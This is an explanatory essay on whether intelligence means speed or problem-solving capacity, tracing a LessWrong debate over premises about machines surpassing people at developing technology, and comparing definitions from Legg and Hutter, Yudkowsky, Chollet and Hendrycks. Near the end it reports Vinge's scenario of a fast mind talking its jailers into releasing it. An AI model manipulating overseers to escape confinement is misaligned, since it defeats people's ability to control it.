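# Intelligence as Speed or as Capacity, and What Each Definition Implies About How Technology Is Created

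## The argument over whether intelligence creates technology

People commonly say that humans have engines and vaccines, and chimpanzees do not, because humans are more intelligent. If intelligence produces technology, then more intelligence, in people or in machines, should produce more technology or produce it sooner. Many who accept the explanation resist that conclusion, partly because they do not all mean the same thing by "intelligence".

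The two most important senses of intelligence here are speed, the ability to reach the same conclusions in less time, and capacity, the ability to solve problems that a lesser mind would not solve with the same time, data or trials. A clerk who adds up a column of figures in half the usual time is more intelligent in the first sense, while a mathematician who proves a theorem that equally diligent colleagues could not prove is more intelligent in the second.

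The difference between the two meanings emerged when commenters argued over whether machines could become better than people at developing technology. They were writing on LessWrong, an internet forum devoted to reasoning and artificial intelligence (AI), under an interview with Michael Littman about the risks of AI. Littman, a computer scientist who then chaired his department at Rutgers University, works on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error.

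### Six premises

One commenter, a sceptic, had quoted a forecast by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's best-known writer on AI. Yudkowsky expected that AI would at some point rise far above anything else around, within weeks or hours, and then quickly make advances that would take people decades. The sceptic called this forecast conjunctive, meaning that many assumptions must all be true for it to hold, and saw no grounds for people's confidence in it. Another commenter, the proponent, replied by breaking a weaker claim into six premises and giving a confidence level for each.

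| Premise | Stated confidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Over the last hundred years people have created systems meant to achieve certain goals. Call these technology. | As good as certain |
| 2. Some technology achieves its goals much better than its nearest biological counterpart. Freight vehicles, for instance, move more goods further and faster than any animal. | As good as certain |
| 3. Biological evolution would have needed millennia to develop equally capable systems. | 0.99 or more, given premise 2 |
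| 4. Human intelligence is primarily responsible for the creation of this technology. | About 0.9, given premise 2 |
| 5. Technology that does what human intelligence does in developing technology is possible in principle. | 0.99 or more, given premise 4 |
| 6. Such machines, if anyone develops them, will be significantly better at developing technology than human intelligence is. | 0.95 or more, given premise 5 |

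The proponent concluded from these premises, with a confidence of 0.8 or more, that people can in principle build systems significantly better than themselves at developing technology. Multiplying the confidences for premises 4, 5 and 6 supports this, giving 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.85. Including premise 3 lowers the result to about 0.84. Premise 4 accounts for more than half of the lost confidence. Lowering it to 0.5, with the other premises unchanged, would reduce the result to about 0.47.

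Strictly, the product is a lower bound, because machines might outdo people at developing technology even if something other than intelligence was mainly responsible for the technology people have. The proponent did not estimate the probability of that. The conclusion is also much weaker than Yudkowsky's forecast, since it concerns only what is possible in principle, not when or how quickly it might happen.

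### Thinking the same thoughts in half the time

A third commenter was uneasy with premise 4, writing that technological progress owes a great deal to tinkering and a kind of evolution, and that the thinking technologists do is not the hardest part. The commenter doubted that technology would develop twice as quickly if all the relevant people could think their current thoughts in half the time, presumably using the time saved to think more. They would still have to build and test things, and the commenter believed that these steps, not design, limit the pace of progress.

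Yudkowsky's forecast imagined an AI that develops molecular nanotechnology, machinery built at the scale of molecules, by such means as ordering custom proteins over the internet with a 72-hour turnaround. If each order depends on the result of the last, the AI gets ten rounds of results in a month, however fast it thinks. To finish within the month, it must need no more than ten rounds, where human chemists might need many more. That would depend on capacity, meaning how much the AI learns from each trial. Speed would achieve the same result only if much more thinking between trials could replace trials.

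The objector worried that the argument might equivocate, using a word in one sense in one step and in another sense in a later step, but did not conclude that premise 4 was wrong. A reader might grant premise 4 at 0.9 while thinking of everything that human minds contribute to invention, including insight, and then grant premise 6 at 0.95 while thinking of how much faster electronic circuits are than nerve cells. Both judgements may be reasonable, but multiplying them would be a mistake, because the quality that explains past technology would be different from the quality that machines have more of.

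The proponent accepted the warning and invited the objector to point out any such slip, but protested that the premises did not imply people thinking the same thoughts in half the time. The objector had not meant to suggest that they did, and had used the thought experiment to separate intelligence, as one input, from the other things that technology requires. The proponent then conceded that if intelligence is the ability to reach the same conclusions faster, it has "almost nothing to do with technological development", and that premises 4 to 6 probably needed rewriting without the word "intelligence".

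This concedes more than the objector asked for. Someone who doubts that doubling the speed of thought would double the speed of technological development can still believe that it would raise it by half, or by a tenth, depending on how much of the work consists of thinking. The two commenters were also comparing intelligence with different alternatives. The proponent compared it with human muscle and covert help from technologically advanced aliens, and intelligence is easily a better explanation of technology than either. The objector was comparing it with building and testing, which the proponent did not mention.

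### Evolution, experiment and Littman's view

The sceptic also thought premise 4 misleading, but for a different reason. The sceptic argued that people differ from biological evolution in having goals, but that scientific knowledge itself advances largely through an evolutionary process. Presumably the sceptic meant that researchers try many variations, most of which fail, and that others keep and copy the ones that work. The sceptic's example, an extreme version of the half-the-time thought experiment, was a Babylonian mathematician uploaded into a supercomputer. The mathematician would think enormously fast, but the sceptic saw no reason to expect modern physics to result, because nothing would point the way to the missing ideas.

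Another commenter imagined a competent engineer transported to ancient Greece, who could make amazing devices with the technology of the time although the Greeks were nowhere near inventing them. The engineer's advantage is knowledge that other people accumulated over two thousand years, and it doesn't require a faster or better brain. Yet the engineer would outscore the Greeks on any practical test of capacity, by finding solutions that they do not find with the same resources. This makes it hard to credit technology to capacity while also locating that capacity inside individual heads.

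The sceptic also doubted the capacity sense. That humans surpass chimpanzees does not prove that anything could surpass humans in the same way, and there may be no class of problems that machines can solve but people equipped with good software cannot. The proponent took this as a denial of premise 5 or premise 6 and found it as implausible as denying that engineers can build machines that beat legs at locomotion or plants at converting sunlight to useful work. Another commenter argued that people must be about as bad at physics and engineering as a species can be while still building a technological civilisation, since otherwise they would have built one earlier in their evolution. This assumes that civilisation follows promptly once brains are good enough. But people with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone built an engine, so something besides brains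 delayed the engine.

Littman's answers lean towards the objector. An interviewer asked him how likely a human-level AI was to modify itself into massively superhuman intelligence within hours, within days or in less than five years, and he put the probability at essentially zero. He was not sure exactly what intelligence is, but he did not think even superhuman introspection could greatly increase it. He thinks intelligence involves experimenting with the world and seeing what works. Anything short of the real world is, in his view, an approximation that is excellent for proposing solutions but not sufficient for evaluating them. When the interviewer specified a human-level AI running at human speed with a very fast internet connection, Littman kept his estimate near zero for a span of days but raised it to 1% for five years, because that is at least enough time for some experimentation.

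One commenter under the interview doubted that so much experiment is necessary. The commenter argued that a machine with a preference for simple hypotheses and plenty of computing power could probably work out the physics of our universe from very little observation, and that computing power also limits some engineering tasks, such as predicting how proteins fold. If that is right, the amount of testing a technology requires depends on who is doing the thinking, and the objector's bottleneck constrains some minds more than others.

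Littman has continued to argue against the more alarming forecasts. Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*, reports that Littman tested the threat of "runaway intelligence" against Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, and against the NP-completeness of problems associated with human intelligence. He argued against alarm again on Amii's podcast, in *Why AI isn’t as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025).

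NP-complete problems are a large family of problems for which every known general method takes time that, in the worst case, grows extremely fast with the size of the problem. In the LessWrong comments, Littman mentioned one of them, 3-SAT, which asks whether any assignment of true and false to the variables of a certain kind of logical formula makes the whole formula true. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps for n variables. If a computer can handle at most 50 variables in a day this way, a computer twice as fast can handle 51, while a better algorithm that takes 1.5^n steps can handle 85 on the original machine. Littman noted that researchers had been lowering the base of the exponential, the 2 in 2^n, for decades. On such problems, added speed helps very little and a new idea helps a lot, which is roughly the distinction that the proponent and the objector were trying to draw.

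### Defining a word by a measurement

The established scientific remedy for a word whose meaning shifts like this is an operational definition, which states the procedure or test that measures the thing defined. The idea comes from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who created pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. All the known gauges broke down at those pressures, and Bridgman had to ask what "pressure" could mean when no one could measure it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Einstein's special theory of relativity also led him towards this idea. Einstein had recognised that judging whether two distant events happen at the same time takes a different operation from judging it for two events in one place, and that physicists had never specified the operation for distant events.

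In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman concluded that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations used to measure it. His main example was length. People measure the distance to a goalpost with a rod and the distance to the moon by timing light, and Bridgman held that these two sets of operations make two concepts, which should strictly have two names. He allowed scientists to keep a single name for practical purposes, provided that the procedures gave the same numbers wherever both could apply.

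A psychologist can time people on easy problems, or remove the time limit and raise the difficulty until they fail. These are different operations, so by Bridgman's standard they define two concepts, and only agreement between the two sets of scores would justify using one name for both.

Psychologists adopted operational definitions more eagerly than physicists did, though the best-known example predates Bridgman's book. Edwin Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), defined intelligence as whatever the intelligence tests measure. He based this on consistent patterns in test scores. When a large number of people take a test, their scores differ widely, and those who repeat it cannot change their scores much, however hard they try. A different test shows roughly the same differences between individuals, so the tests do measure something stable, whatever it should be called.

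Philosophers objected to the strict doctrine that a word means only the procedure used to measure it. Under that doctrine, an intelligence test measures intelligence by definition, so no one can ask whether it measures intelligence well. Bridgman himself admitted in 1938 that his statement went too far when taken out of context. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a more modest practice survived, in which researchers say which measurements they will treat as signs of a concept and leave the rest of its meaning open. The psychologist Edward Tolman, for example, operationalised hunger in rats as the time since their last feeding without denying that hunger is a feeling.

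Premise 4 shows why the modest version is useful. Under Boring's definition, the premise means that whatever people use to do well in tests is primarily responsible for the steam engine and the transistor. That may be true, but it would need evidence, and a confidence of 0.9 no longer looks like common sense.

### Doing without the word

The proponent's offer to rewrite the premises while "tabooing" the word refers to a different technique, well known on LessWrong, in which people stop using a word and instead say what they meant by it. The name comes from a party game in which players must get a partner to guess a word without saying it. Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words* (2008) applies the technique to the old puzzle of whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. Albert says that it does, and Barry disagrees. Without the word "sound", Albert says that the tree generates acoustic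 vibrations and Barry says that it generates no auditory experience, and each can accept the other's claim. Tabooing words would not resolve a disagreement about whether Socrates will die after drinking hemlock, because Albert and Barry would expect different events.

Yudkowsky recommends trying to do without a disputed word before trying to define it. He advises people to drop its short synonyms too, to avoid coining a replacement, and to describe what they would observe and what mechanism produces it. He also points out that this method exposes false agreement. Several futurists may all expect "artificial intelligence" within thirty years, but turn out to expect quite different things when they can't use the phrase.

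Philosophers call Albert and Barry's quarrel a verbal dispute, which is a disagreement that arises only because the parties use a word differently. David Chalmers takes his leading example in *Verbal Disputes* from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them, and people disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. Once the parties make that distinction, they have nothing left to argue about. Chalmers also allows for partly verbal disputes, in which the parties disagree about the facts as well as the word.

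Chalmers proposes the method of elimination to tell these cases apart. The parties stop using the contested term and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about. The disagreement must be about more than words, and it must be part of the original dispute. As a rough check, if reasonable parties came to agree on whether the new sentence is true, they should also come to agree on the original one. If they can find such a sentence, the dispute has substance. If they cannot, it is wholly verbal, unless the contested term is so basic that nothing else in the language can express the issue. Chalmers gives the example of a language whose only moral word is "good", where barring the word would leave people unable to express a real moral disagreement. "Intelligence" is hardly that basic, since English has plenty of words for times, trials and solved problems.

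Chalmers accepts new labels more readily than Yudkowsky does. When two people give rival answers to a question such as "What is freedom?", he labels the answers freedom₁ and freedom₂ and asks what the two people still disagree about. The speed sense and the capacity sense are labels of this kind, and they are harmless as long as everyone can replace them with the descriptions they abbreviate. Chalmers would also have people ask less often what a thing really is and more often what they want it to explain. The proponent already does this in part in premise 5, which refers to the "technology-developing functions" of human intelligence and so identifies it by what it does. But this reading makes premise 4 nearly empty, because the premise then amounts to the claim that whatever in people develops technology is responsible for developing technology.

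The diagnosis matters because, as Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, if a philosophical dispute really is merely verbal, it should be declared over. The proponent's concession might tempt a reader to do that with the dispute about premise 4.

By Chalmers's test, which bars the word "intelligence" and checks whether any disagreement remains, the dispute was only partly verbal. Without the word, the original claim becomes two. The first is that technology would arrive about twice as fast if everyone who develops it reached the same conclusions in half the time. The objector doubts this, and the proponent does not defend it. The second is that technology would arrive much faster if the people or machines developing it could find solutions that nobody now finds with the same time, data and trials, even if each round of building and testing took as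 long as it does today. The proponent, who gave premise 6 a confidence of 0.95, has every reason to accept this. The objector, who thinks that much technology comes from tinkering and that intelligent action is not the hardest part, has some reason to resist it. The remaining disagreement is about how many rounds of building and testing a more capable mind could skip.

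## Definitions of intelligence and what each does to the argument

After their exchange, the proponent and the objector still had reason to disagree about how many rounds of building and testing could be skipped by a more capable mind. Whether skipping them makes a mind more intelligent depends on the definition of intelligence. Shane Legg, a computer scientist who later became a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, collected 71 definitions. Those most used in arguments about AI treat time very differently, so premises 4 to 6 look stronger under some than under others.

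### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply to any machine, however unlike a human being. They reviewed what psychologists had written and concluded that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into an equation. An agent, which may be a program, an animal or a person pressing keys, takes turns with an environment. In each cycle the agent receives an observation and a reward, and replies with an action. Its universal intelligence is

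Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over every μ in E.

Here π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so an environment with a 10-bit description counts eight times as much as one with a 13-bit description. Σ adds up the weighted rewards, and Υ is the total.

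The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Different weights could rank the same agents differently.

No term in the equation stands for thinking time. Two agents that always choose the same actions have the same Υ, even if one takes a microsecond over each action and the other takes a century. Legg and Hutter left time out on purpose. They knew of definitions that mention limited resources, including one by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that names time, and called the addition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if limits on computation are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition needn't mention them. If someone discovered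 a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they used so much computation. They also argued that no one would think a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

How fast an agent learns from data affects its score. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can only go up or down, and it earns a reward whenever its latest action differs from the one before. The available reward halves each cycle, from 1/8 in cycle 3 to 1/16 in cycle 4, and so on. An agent that works out the pattern by cycle 3 collects a total of 1/4 from then on, while one that takes until cycle 10 collects 1/512, plus whatever it earned earlier by luck. Each cycle is a trial, which may last a second or a year.

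This definition is very close to the capacity sense. A mind that needs three prototypes would tend to score higher than one that needs ten. A mind would not score higher just for thinking faster, such as by spending an hour on each prototype instead of a month. Speed can affect the score if each cycle lasts a fixed length of time, because a slow agent would then spend many cycles doing nothing. Even then, speed would matter only in environments that reward haste, and only as one of many causes of success.

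The equation gives little support to Premise 4, because nobody knows the Υ of a human being. Legg and Hutter suspected that it might not be very high compared with that of some machine-learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a practical test is hard to build because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Hutter had suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts running time, but this would be the running time of the program describing the environment, not the agent's.

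### Results divided by resources

If intelligence is purely the ability to achieve goals, then getting richer makes a person more intelligent. *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, a chapter of an online book about AI, gives the example of someone who receives ten billion dollars from Bill Gates. This person can now achieve many more goals in many more environments, but has hardly become more intelligent. The chapter therefore divides an agent's ability to achieve its goals, called its optimization power, by the resources it uses. This gives what Yudkowsky calls "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" means that the ability extends across different kinds of problems. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but only a human looks at both and builds a dam with a honeycomb structure.

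Yudkowsky proposed this definition in October 2008. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, the divisor may be either the resources needed or the amount of optimization that had already gone into the system. He measures optimization power by how rare outcomes as good as the agent's are among all possible outcomes. If only one in 1,024 is as good, the agent has ten bits of optimization power, since 2^10 = 1,024.

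Yudkowsky soon had to defend both the numerator and the denominator, in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) and the comments under it. A commenter named Toby objected to the numerator with the task of outputting ten million identical bits. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code would achieve it. Writing ten million bits that encode a pleasant song is worth fewer bits, because many more strings qualify, but it is much harder. Yudkowsky answered that the uniform string is easy only for someone who already sees the short program that produces it. A mind that could only submit random strings and learn whether each was right would find the uniform string harder than the song. His answer also illustrates the capacity sense of intelligence, since seeing the program replaces a hopeless number of trials.

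The economist Robin Hanson thought dividing optimization by resources made little sense. He suggested a production function instead, which describes a system's output on a task as a function of its inputs and features. Such a function shows how much the output rises when one input rises and the others stay the same. Yudkowsky agreed that dividing by resources was "very naive". He imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion computing steps and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both achieve 40 bits per trillion steps, but an 80-bit outcome is about a trillion times rarer than a 40-bit one, so the mind that found it is probably better designed.

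He was willing to settle for a ranking in which the more intelligent of two minds is the one that does better with the same resources. That would be enough to put human engineers above natural selection. He expected that if engineers had the same 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments that natural selection has had, they would produce things overwhelmingly superior to biology.

This definition treats time as one of several resources, so whether a faster mind is more intelligent depends on which resources one counts. A mind that reaches the same conclusions in half the time is twice as intelligent if only time counts, but no more intelligent if only trials count. If computing steps count, a faster chip doesn't make a program more intelligent, because the program still takes the same steps to the same result. The chip is an added resource, like the ten billion dollars. By this measure, the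 fact that electronic circuits are faster than nerve cells shows that machines will have plentiful resources, not that they will be intelligent.

### Efficiency at acquiring skills

The AI researcher François Chollet also defines intelligence as a kind of efficiency, but the resource he counts is information. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task is no sign of intelligence by itself, because a developer can buy any amount of skill by building in knowledge or supplying endless practice. What matters is how efficiently a system turns what it starts with and what it encounters into new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula averages the following quantity over a chosen range of tasks:

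(skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience).

Generalization difficulty is a number from 0 to 1. It is high when the behaviour that works in new situations differs greatly from the simplest behaviour that worked in training. Priors are the share of the information in the solution that the system already contains at the start. Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during training. Suppose two learners reach the same skill at the same task, and each starts with priors worth 0.1. If the first needs experience worth 0.3 and the second needs 0.7, the first scores twice as high, because the score is divided by the sum of priors and experience, which is 0.4 for the first and 0.8 for the second.

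Chollet's formula does not include time. It counts experience in steps, and a step may take any length of time. If a fast learner absorbs everything it needs in the first ten steps of a course and a slow learner needs all hundred, Chollet counts ten steps of experience for the fast learner and a hundred for the slow one. He later mentions time efficiency, along with efficiency in computation, energy and risk, as something others might add for particular purposes.

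Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), follows the same approach. The test-taker sees about three examples of one coloured grid changing into another, must infer the rule, and gets three attempts to apply it to a new grid. The score is the share of puzzles solved. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, includes a speaker who had always thought of intelligence as a capacity and not a process. The other doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts such efficiency as one manifestation of it.

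Chollet's definition helps with the case of the engineer transported to ancient Greece, who would beat the Greeks on any practical test of capacity. The engineer's education goes in the denominator, as priors or experience, so the engineer may turn out to be no more intelligent than the Greeks. But the definition also makes premise 4 much harder to defend. If most of the difference between a Greek workshop and a modern one comes from what people have been able to learn from others, then the efficiency of individual learners explains only part of modern technology.

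### One ability among ten

Psychologists who study test scores now mostly describe intelligence as a set of related abilities instead of looking for a single formula. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to machines. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over more than a century by analysing which test scores rise and fall together.

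The list has ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Speed means doing simple things quickly. Its ten parts, worth 1% each, include reading, copying text, doing sums, reacting to a signal and moving a pointer on a screen, but none of them measures how quickly someone solves a hard problem.

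Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 (2023) a total score of 27% and GPT-5 (2025) a total of 57%. Both models scored 3% out of a possible 10% for speed, so the whole 30-point gain came from other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues also noted that GPT-5 often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode. Both models are now old, and Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expected a successor, GPT-5.4, to do better when it worked as an agent, especially on memory. But the two scores still show that, under this definition, a system can become much more intelligent without becoming any faster.

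Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticizes giving every ability equal weight by comparing two imagined systems. One scores 90% on speed and nothing on storing memories, and the other scores 90% on knowledge and nothing on speed. Each pair of scores adds nine points to the total, but Reynolds argues that the two failures are not alike, because a system that cannot retain anything lacks something essential to general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that a total can hide a crippling weakness, and they recommend reporting the whole profile.

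Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory does not settle where speed belongs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the theory to measure how general an AI system is, but assesses processing speed and reaction time separately from generality. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reduces the theory's ten abilities to two dimensions and puts speed in the fluid one, which psychologists associate with reasoning about new problems.

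The more serious limitation for the argument about technology is that the scale stops at 100%, the level of a highly proficient, well-educated adult. A machine that reads a million times faster than that adult gets the same score for reading speed as one that only keeps up. Premise 6 is about machines that are better than people, so no score on this scale can express it.

### Premises 4 to 6 without the word

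The proponent had suggested rewriting the premises without "intelligence". The definitions offer at least four ways to do it.

| What "intelligence" stood for | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Premise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | People have technology mainly because they reach the same conclusions sooner than other creatures do. | Machines could in principle reach those conclusions as soon as people do. | Such machines would reach them much sooner, and would develop technology much better as a result. |
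| Range of solvable problems | People have technology mainly because they can solve problems that other creatures cannot solve at all. | Machines could in principle solve the same problems. | Such machines would also solve technological problems that people cannot. |
| Results per unit of resources | People have technology mainly because they achieve more with the same time, materials and trials than other creatures or evolution do. | Machines could in principle achieve as much with the same resources. | Such machines would achieve much more with them. |
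| Whatever produces technology | People have technology mainly because of whatever it is in people that produces technology. | Machines could in principle have whatever that is. | Such machines would produce technology much better than people do. |

If intelligence means speed, premise 4 is the weak point, because the proponent had already said that intelligence in this sense has almost nothing to do with technological development. The first half of premise 6 is easy to believe because electronics are fast, but the second half depends on how much of the work is thinking.

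Premise 4 is stronger on the range reading, because chimpanzees do not seem to be slowly on their way to building engines. Premise 6 is weaker. The sceptic in the original exchange doubted that machines can solve any class of problems that people with good software cannot. "Cannot solve at all" is also a strange standard. Legg and Hutter point out that solving a problem in the very long run may take hardly any intelligence, since trying a vast number of possible solutions may eventually work. By that standard, evolution would count as highly capable because it produced eyes and wings.

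The resource reading avoids that result by counting the resources the search uses, and it fits the dispute best. Premise 3, that evolution would have needed millennia to match human technology, supports premise 4 directly if people are being compared with evolution, but gives it less support if they are being compared with another group of people who have inherited less knowledge. Premise 6 becomes the claim that machines could get much more out of each trial, hour or dollar than people do, which is roughly what the objector had reason to doubt.

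The last reading defines intelligence as "whatever it is in people that produces technology", which makes premise 4 true by definition. If hands, language or a willingness to copy one's neighbours made the difference, they would count as intelligence, and premise 4 would still be true. No discovery about people could count against it, so confidence in it should be practically 1 rather than 0.9. For the same reason, premise 4 doesn't specify what a machine would need to have, and all the doubt moves to the other premises. Machines would have to supply everything in people that contributes to invention, including hands or language if those matter, so the proponent's 0.99 for premise 5 no longer looks cautious.

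Few people would adopt the circular reading deliberately, but it is easy to slip into. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, one of Yudkowsky's requirements is that a good definition should give a very high score to something that could build nanotechnology and enclose a star in solar collectors, but not to something that couldn't build a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted to. This is a reasonable check on whether a definition still matches what people care about. But someone who chooses a definition because it gives high scores to builders of technology cannot then treat the link between intelligence and technology as a discovery. Premise 4 is informative only if someone can measure intelligence without looking at the technology, as Chollet does with coloured grids, and then check whether people who have more of it invent more.

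### One word in two senses

The equivocation that worried the objector comes from reading "intelligence" as everything that minds contribute to technology in premise 4, but as speed in premise 6. Each premise is then plausible, but together they do not support the conclusion. Similarly, cooks are mainly responsible for good restaurant meals, and a machine can chop onions faster than any cook, but it doesn't follow that the machine will produce better meals.

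One way to repair the argument is to use the broad sense of intelligence throughout. Premise 6 then means that machines will surpass people in whatever combination of insight, patience and judgement invention requires. That may be true, but the speed of circuits alone no longer justifies a confidence of 0.95. The alternative is to use the speed sense throughout, but then premise 4 becomes doubtful.

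Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone who reads all the premises in the speed sense gives premise 4 a confidence of only 0.2. If premises 5 and 6 keep their original values, the product falls from about 0.85 to 0.2 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.19. Those values would also need rethinking, because the proponent gave each one assuming an earlier premise was true, and that premise now means something different.

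The conclusion may still be likely, because the product of 0.19 is only a lower bound on its probability. If the objector is right that building and testing matter more than thinking, machines that ran ten thousand experiments at once might still develop technology better than people do, without being more intelligent in any sense discussed so far. If the conclusion has an even chance of being true when the three premises do not all hold, its total probability is 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.5, or about 0.59. If that chance is only one in ten, the total is about 0.27. A reader who doubts premise 4 therefore loses a reason to believe the conclusion and has to estimate its probability on other grounds.

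### Whether the word explains anything

A more sweeping objection is that "intelligence" explains nothing, however it is defined. In a play by Molière, a medical student explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive virtue, which only restates that it puts people to sleep. People see that humans have engines, infer that humans are intelligent, and then use intelligence to explain why humans have engines. If that is all they are doing, premise 4 explains no more than the student's answer does.

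The defence is that a word can help explain something without describing the mechanism. "The cheetah catches gazelles because it is fast" rules out poison, wearing the gazelles down over several days, and hunting in large numbers, even though it doesn't describe the cheetah's muscles or spine. Anyone can also check the cheetah's speed with a stopwatch when it isn't hunting. Similarly, saying that humans have technology because they are intelligent rules out muscle and an instinct for building engines like the beaver's instinct for building dams. It also rules out brain size alone, since whales have bigger brains than people do.

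This defence is sound, but it does not help against the objector's rival explanation, that technology comes from building and testing, because intelligent people also do the building and testing. Intelligence also cannot be timed unless the speaker names a test.

Even a good explanation of this kind does not show that more of the same quality would produce more of the result. Speed may be the main reason cheetahs catch gazelles, but a cheetah twice as fast might catch few more if it already loses most of its prey on sharp turns. In terms of Hanson's production function, Premise 4 is about how much human intelligence has contributed in total, whereas the hope that more intelligence will bring more technology is about how much output rises when only that input increases. The total contribution could be enormous even if adding more intelligence would increase output only slightly.

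### Power instead of intelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the vagueness of "intelligence" has made it hard to think clearly about advanced AI. They would rather reason about a system's power, meaning its ability to modify its environment, which they distinguish from its capability. Human biology has changed little since before people had much technology, but human power has grown enormously because people acquired knowledge and tools. AI is another tool that can add to that power.

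Yudkowsky divides by resources to remove the ten billion dollars from the comparison, but Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to keep it in, because someone with that much money can change more of the world. Their main concern is whether people can keep control of AI, and for that purpose what a machine has permission and means to do may matter more than how clever it is.

Power is less useful for explaining where technology comes from. Technology is one of the main sources of human power, so "people have technology because they have power" gets much of the causation backwards. The proposal does improve premise 6 by suggesting that machines be compared with people who have their own laboratories, libraries and AI tools, rather than with unaided people. The sceptic had the same comparison in mind when speaking of people with good software. A machine might easily surpass a lone engineer and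 still add little to what a well-equipped company can do.

### What a better definition leaves open

Agreeing on a definition can settle some disputes. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". A definition lets people check such a claim. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and finds that the systems they tested in 2025 do not qualify, because the definition requires parity across the full range of abilities and the systems' abilities were very uneven.

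Agreeing on a definition does not settle the dispute about technology. *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* claims only that people who drop the word will be closer to arguing about facts. If the proponent and the objector both adopt the resource reading and agree to count trials, they can state their disagreement exactly. The proponent expects a better mind to need far fewer prototypes for a new engine or drug, and the objector expects it to need nearly as many as people do now. Who is right depends on how much can be learned from a failed prototype, how much of that people currently miss, and whether any amount of thought could have predicted the failure.

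## Whether a mind that is only faster can do what a better one can

If engineers could predict why a prototype will fail by thinking about it for longer, then engineers who think a thousand times faster might avoid the failure without being any better at engineering. Enough speed would then amount to capacity. If no amount of their kind of thinking would be enough, speed and capacity remain different however fast the engineers become. People have argued about this since at least the 1990s, mostly by asking whether a dog that thought much faster could reach human insights.

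### A dog with a thousand years to think

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind equivalent to a human one that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which is something more that he found hard to describe. He asked readers to imagine running a dog's mind at very high speed and to consider whether a thousand years of living as a dog would produce any human insight. He evidently thought not, but he added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

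He thought even weak superhumanity could be dangerous. He imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly, and had little doubt that the prisoner would talk them into opening the door within a few years of the prisoner's own time. Three years for the prisoner would be about a minute and a half for the jailers. He also expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but at that rate three weeks outside would be more than 57,000 years for the mind.

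*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports computer scientist Toby Walsh's version of the dog argument. Walsh argues that a dog will never beat a decent human chess player, however fast it thinks, so faster computers need not become smarter than people.

The strong intuition that a sped-up dog would never reach human insight may depend heavily on the choice of animal. A dog does not write anything down, set itself problems or build on last year's conclusions, so it would not spend a thousand years of life working on anything. People do all of those things. The example shows that some minds cannot gain insight from more time alone, but it leaves open whether human minds share that limit.

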